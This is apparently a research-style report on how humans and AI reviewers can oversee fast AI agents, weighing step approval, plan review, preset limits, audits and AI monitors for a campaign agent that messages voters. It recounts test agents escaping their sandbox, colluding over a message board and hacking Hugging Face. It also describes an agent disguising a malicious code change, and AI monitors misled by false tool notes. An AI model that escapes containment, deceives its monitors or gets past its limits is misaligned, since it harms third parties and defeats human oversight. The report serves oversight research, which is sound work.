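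Other signs also suggest that reviewers were still checking the code. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues warn, however, that reversals are a coarse measure of quality. They don't count bugs that developers fix with a new change, failures that customers notice, or code that works but becomes hard to maintain. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said their code had become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. The firm was also a favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

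The study also doesn't show what kept the reversal rate down. The automated reviewers may have caught errors that people would have found, or developers may have checked the agents' work before submitting it. Much of the earlier human review may also have contributed little. To separate these explanations, a firm would have to randomly choose which changes get a human reviewer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covers projects from 224 organisations, found that human review comments per line fell for changes both with and without traces of AI. AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a formal human review, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few very productive people whose work gets little review may account for most of the gap.

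The study of the firm and Anthropic's trial also measure different decisions. He and colleagues looked at the firm's finished code, which tests can check and developers can reverse after release. The testers in Anthropic's trial decided whether a command should run, and for some commands that is the last chance to prevent the damage. A stable reversal rate at one firm is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous commands its developers approved before the code was finished.

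## What the evidence predicts for fast AI agents

A campaign's AI agent might answer voters at 1,000 messages an hour, and the campaign has to decide where in that process a person should look. The evidence from pilots, clinicians, traders, editors and developers supports four predictions:

- People who approve every action will catch few of the rare errors.
- Reviewing an agent's plan will work better than reviewing its steps.
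- Limits set in advance will stop more harm than warnings shown in the moment.
- Review after the fact will protect people only where someone can undo the effect, and nobody can make a voter unread a message.

The prediction about plans is the least certain. All four extrapolate from work that differs in important ways from supervising an agent.

### How agents differ from earlier automation

An agent uses the result of each step in the next one, so if it misreads a candidate's position early on, it may repeat the mistake in every later reply. A pathologist's mistake about one tissue image, by contrast, doesn't change the next image. Even an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will make at least one error in about 39% of 500-step tasks. The Social Science Research Council, summarising fieldwork on agents in a computational biology laboratory, warns that small mistakes can cascade because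 agents act fast and across many systems.

Linked steps could also help a supervisor, because an early error may leave traces in later steps. If an error showed up in five later steps and she had an independent 14% chance of noticing it in each, she would have a 53% chance of noticing it at least once. But she might notice it too late, and someone who overlooks the first trace will often overlook the others for the same reason.

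An autopilot shows an altitude, while an agent built on a language model also writes the plan, the reason for each request and the summary of what it did. Much of the reviewer's evidence therefore comes from the system she is checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue, though they have not measured the effect, that training could make this worse by favouring confident summaries that are easy to skim. This could happen if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly.

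Agents increasingly work in groups. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures. A person who reviews one agent at a time may miss these failures.

### What people noticed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's August technical report describes what its staff noticed and did.

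| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Evaluations continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
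| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in | They stopped the evaluations and blocked the test from running |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

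The activity that led to the break-in began on 8 July, 11 days after the on-call staff decided to let an evaluation continue, so too little time per decision doesn't explain what happened. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, OpenAI's responders read and investigated their alerts. But in early July they treated the problem mainly as a fault in one piece of software, which they fixed before resuming the tests. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant.

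The decision of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. A test of hacking skills naturally sets off security alerts, so responders had an innocent explanation for them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also let outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at the company for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Reading 70,000 items at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours. The researchers instead delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

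OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover, and it could redact non-public information. Its own investigation was outside the investigators' scope, so the timeline of what staff noticed relies on the company's account.

### Approving every action will catch few rare errors

The most direct support is Anthropic's trial, in which 1,053 testers blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people also miss many errors when they review finished code instead of clicking through prompts. In the study, 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they moved on only when satisfied with the result.

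Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor therefore can't rely on feeling unsure to know when to check more carefully. Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If attention does fade after a single good result, it won't last through hundreds of an agent's harmless actions.

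Showing people more of what an agent did may not make their reviews more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they reviewed the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

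Some results are more encouraging. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreaching actions when such actions were common. Dissanayake's participants improved from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects. Feedback and expertise may therefore raise the detection rate considerably. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 31% of practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step, so averages may also hide a careful minority.

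A company could test the prediction by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in developers' own projects for several weeks, about one for every 500 real actions. If people who had to approve each action stopped most of the planted ones, the prediction would be wrong.

### Reviewing plans will work better than reviewing steps

A developer with ten minutes to supervise a 200-step task can spend three seconds on each step or ten minutes on the plan. The developer also sees the plan before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easy. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than they reject permission prompts.

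The advantage of reviewing a plan depends on how much of the potential harm the plan reveals. Suppose that people catch 14% of harmful actions when they approve each step, and half of the harmful actions that are visible in a plan. Reviewing the plan would prevent more harm if more than 28% of the harmful actions were visible in it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. For example, a reviewer could easily question a plan to delete old customer records, but would not see a wrong folder name in the command that carries it out.

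Better plans may help people review an agent's work. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a system that sets out an agent's assumptions and lets developers edit each part of its plan. Sixteen developers used both this system and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new system, they directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to verify it, and they reported more control, but they took longer. The experiment compared two kinds of plan, so it doesn't show that either is better than approving steps.

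In the same researchers' interviews with ten practitioners, six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through. One said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter" after repeated confirmations. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could reverse it. That is reasonable for a developer, but a campaign whose agent replies to voters live has no later chance to check a message before it goes out.

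Plans can mislead careful readers too. Felder and colleagues cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with the much older model GPT-3.5, as evidence that plausible plans lead people to trust them when they shouldn't. They also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given.

A fair test would have one group review the agent's plans and another approve its individual steps. Both groups would have the same agent and the same total reviewing time, with errors planted in both the plans and the steps. The prediction fails if reviewing plans prevents no more harm than approving steps.

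### Limits set in advance will stop more than warnings

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of a mistaken order, but the trader overrode every soft block. Like the soft blocks, the 27 June alert at OpenAI was a warning that people could let pass. A rule that paused any evaluation in which agents made unapproved contact would have stopped that run without anyone having to judge how serious it was. The rule might also have stopped many harmless runs.

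The same incident is the best evidence against this prediction. OpenAI had set limits in advance to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but the limits failed. Unlike a trading system with an order limit, a capable agent may search for a way past a limit that prevents it from completing its task. OpenAI now says nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and it is adding several independent ones.

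People may also be reluctant to set firm limits. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules mostly chose to be asked each time, so their rules worked as warnings rather than limits. They stopped fewer overreaching actions than people who had to approve each action.

A comparison of warnings and firm limits has to count the legitimate actions that each holds up, since a limit that blocked everything would stop all harm but be useless. If warnings stopped as much harm as firm limits and held up the same number of legitimate actions, there would be no reason to prefer the limits.

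### Review after the fact will protect only what someone can undo

Late review can work well for code when developers can reverse a faulty change after release, as they could at the firm that doubled its output. It works less well when an agent deletes files that the user cannot recover. OpenAI could shut down its evaluations and remove the accounts that the agents had created, but it couldn't undo their access to Hugging Face's private code. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking a person only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control".

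A campaign can partly undo a message. It can't retract what a voter has read, but it can send a correction. In a 2020 analysis of 32 studies, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, although the remaining effect was small on average. If the agent gives a voter the wrong polling date, a correction the same evening will probably prevent the harm, but one sent after election day is useless. How much harm the campaign can undo therefore depends on whether the voter has acted on the message, as well as whether she has read it.

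Late review can also protect people who haven't yet received the error. If the agent takes the wrong date from a faulty document, whoever finds the first bad reply can fix the document and prevent further errors. This counts against the strict form of the prediction, at least for errors that repeat.

Researchers could send volunteers a false claim, correct it an hour later, and compare the volunteers with people who never saw the claim. If the two groups held the same beliefs and made the same choices weeks later, late review would protect people better than predicted here.

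Developers can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and staged execution. A campaign could send a mass text to 100 voters, wait an hour for complaints, then send it to the other 9,900. Staged sending doesn't work for individual replies, because each goes to only one person.

### When agents work in teams

A campaign might use one agent to do research, another to write and a third to choose recipients. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent built on the same model.

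In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how many cases to miss to save money.

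Teams of AI agents, with one manager and eight programmers, generally missed more cases than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The size of the gap was hard to predict. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A campaign that has tested one agent therefore can't assume that a team of them will behave the same way.

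The team's agents were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent sticks to its own part and none deals with the whole. The same seems to have happened among the people who handled the Chicago Sun-Times reading list. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because an AI model with access to each run's outcome identified the behaviours from transcripts, and because in the news task the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models tested.

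Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions emphasised safety. The table shows how much other arrangements raised the share of sepsis cases caught over that of an ordinary team, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | 13, not statistically significant |
| A safety document written by the manager | 15 |
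| One agent working alone | 24 |
| A safety lead with authority to change any part | 26 |
| The document and the safety lead together | 32 |

All five models came from Anthropic, some of the researchers work there, and the experiment had no human reviewers. The most useful suggestion a campaign can take from it is that one agent or person should be responsible for the final message to the voter and have the authority to change the others' work.

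### Where to put the check

Companies that sell agents often leave users to check the agents' work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". That isn't realistic at 1,000 messages an hour. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can check 15 messages an hour, or 1.5%. To look at all of them, she would have to spend only 3.6 seconds on each.

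The table compares ways of moving the check, assuming that 1% of messages, or ten an hour, contain a false claim.

| Check | Messages that people read per hour | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every message | 1,000, which takes 67 people | Errors that reviewers overlook |
| Approving a plan in advance | 0 | Claims outside the plan, or true claims that the agent misuses |
| Preset limits | 0 | False claims that break no measurable rule |
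| A delay before sending risky messages | 12 | False claims in messages not marked as risky |
| A random audit | 15 | Nearly everything, until an audit reveals a pattern |
| An AI reviewer that refers doubtful messages | 12 to 28 | Errors that the AI reviewer misses |

For this agent, a plan could be a list of 50 claims it may make. At four minutes each, the campaign could check them all before launch in three hours and 20 minutes. But if one message in ten needed a claim that wasn't on the list, people would have to check 100 messages an hour, which would take nearly seven people working constantly. Otherwise the agent would have to decline to answer those messages.

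Preset limits work for the few things software can verify. The campaign could require every polling date to match the election office's database and stop the agent automatically if complaints passed a certain number. Limits on speed or length would not detect a misleading account of an opponent's tax policy.

A delay alone doesn't create more reviewing time. If the campaign held every message for ten minutes, about 167 would be waiting at any moment, and one reviewer could check only two or three of them before they went out. The reviewer could manage if the campaign held only the 12 riskiest messages an hour. That would keep her busy 80% of the time, and by the earlier queueing formula, those voters would wait about 20 minutes on average, including the check. The other 988 messages would get an immediate reply.

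Random audits are better for measuring errors than for stopping them. At the 78% detection rate assumed earlier for four-minute checks, a person auditing 15 messages an hour would find a false claim about every eight and a half hours. In that time, the agent would send around 85 false claims. The person would audit 600 messages in a 40-hour week. If six contained false claims, the true rate would probably be between 0.4% and 2.2%, which is accurate enough to decide whether to keep the agent running.

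These checks cover different errors, so a campaign could combine several. Verified dates, approved answers to common questions and a small audit would need about one person on duty, who would still see fewer than 2% of the messages.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 messages. If it flagged eight of the ten false ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones, it would send the human reviewer 28 messages an hour, which would take her almost two hours to check. If it wrongly flagged only 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reported for its check on coding agents, it would send her 12. Two thirds of those would be false, so she would no longer be looking for something rare.

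AI reviewers also don't tire, and Anthropic's automated check did as well late in a session as early on. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI was testing its own product on an incident it already understood.

The main objection is that an AI reviewer may share the errors of the system it checks. Wijk and colleagues mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, and agents built on that model had played a small part in it. In a footnote quoted in LessWrong's discussion of the report, they describe an agent that labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have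 overstated the concern. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst intentionally played down the behaviour.

Language models may also trust other software too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Notes with false assurances that a safeguard was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. These missed flaws resemble people's omission errors. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the safeguard and found it.

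Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified claims did not reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the reassurances were false. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Liu and Gao studied short pieces of code in isolation, so the figures may not apply to political messages. Still, a campaign should be wary of letting its drafting system mark a claim as "verified" before the AI reviewer sees it.

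An AI reviewer can miss many more false messages when it shares a source of error with the system it checks. In the example, the reviewer misses two false messages an hour. If half of the false messages came from a faulty document that the reviewer also relied on, it would miss all five of those and perhaps one of the others. Six false messages an hour would then reach voters, and the person handling referrals would see fewer flagged messages than before. Using a different model may reduce this risk, but two models given the same faulty document can still make the same mistake. Giving the reviewer an independent source, such as the original recording of an interview, would address that problem more directly.

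The campaign can measure part of the risk by giving the AI reviewer 100 messages with known errors, all blocked from reaching voters. If it catches 80, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. To find errors that nobody thought to plant, someone also has to audit the messages that the AI reviewer passed. If that person checks 15 messages an hour and two false messages an hour get through, they would find a false one about every 42 hours.
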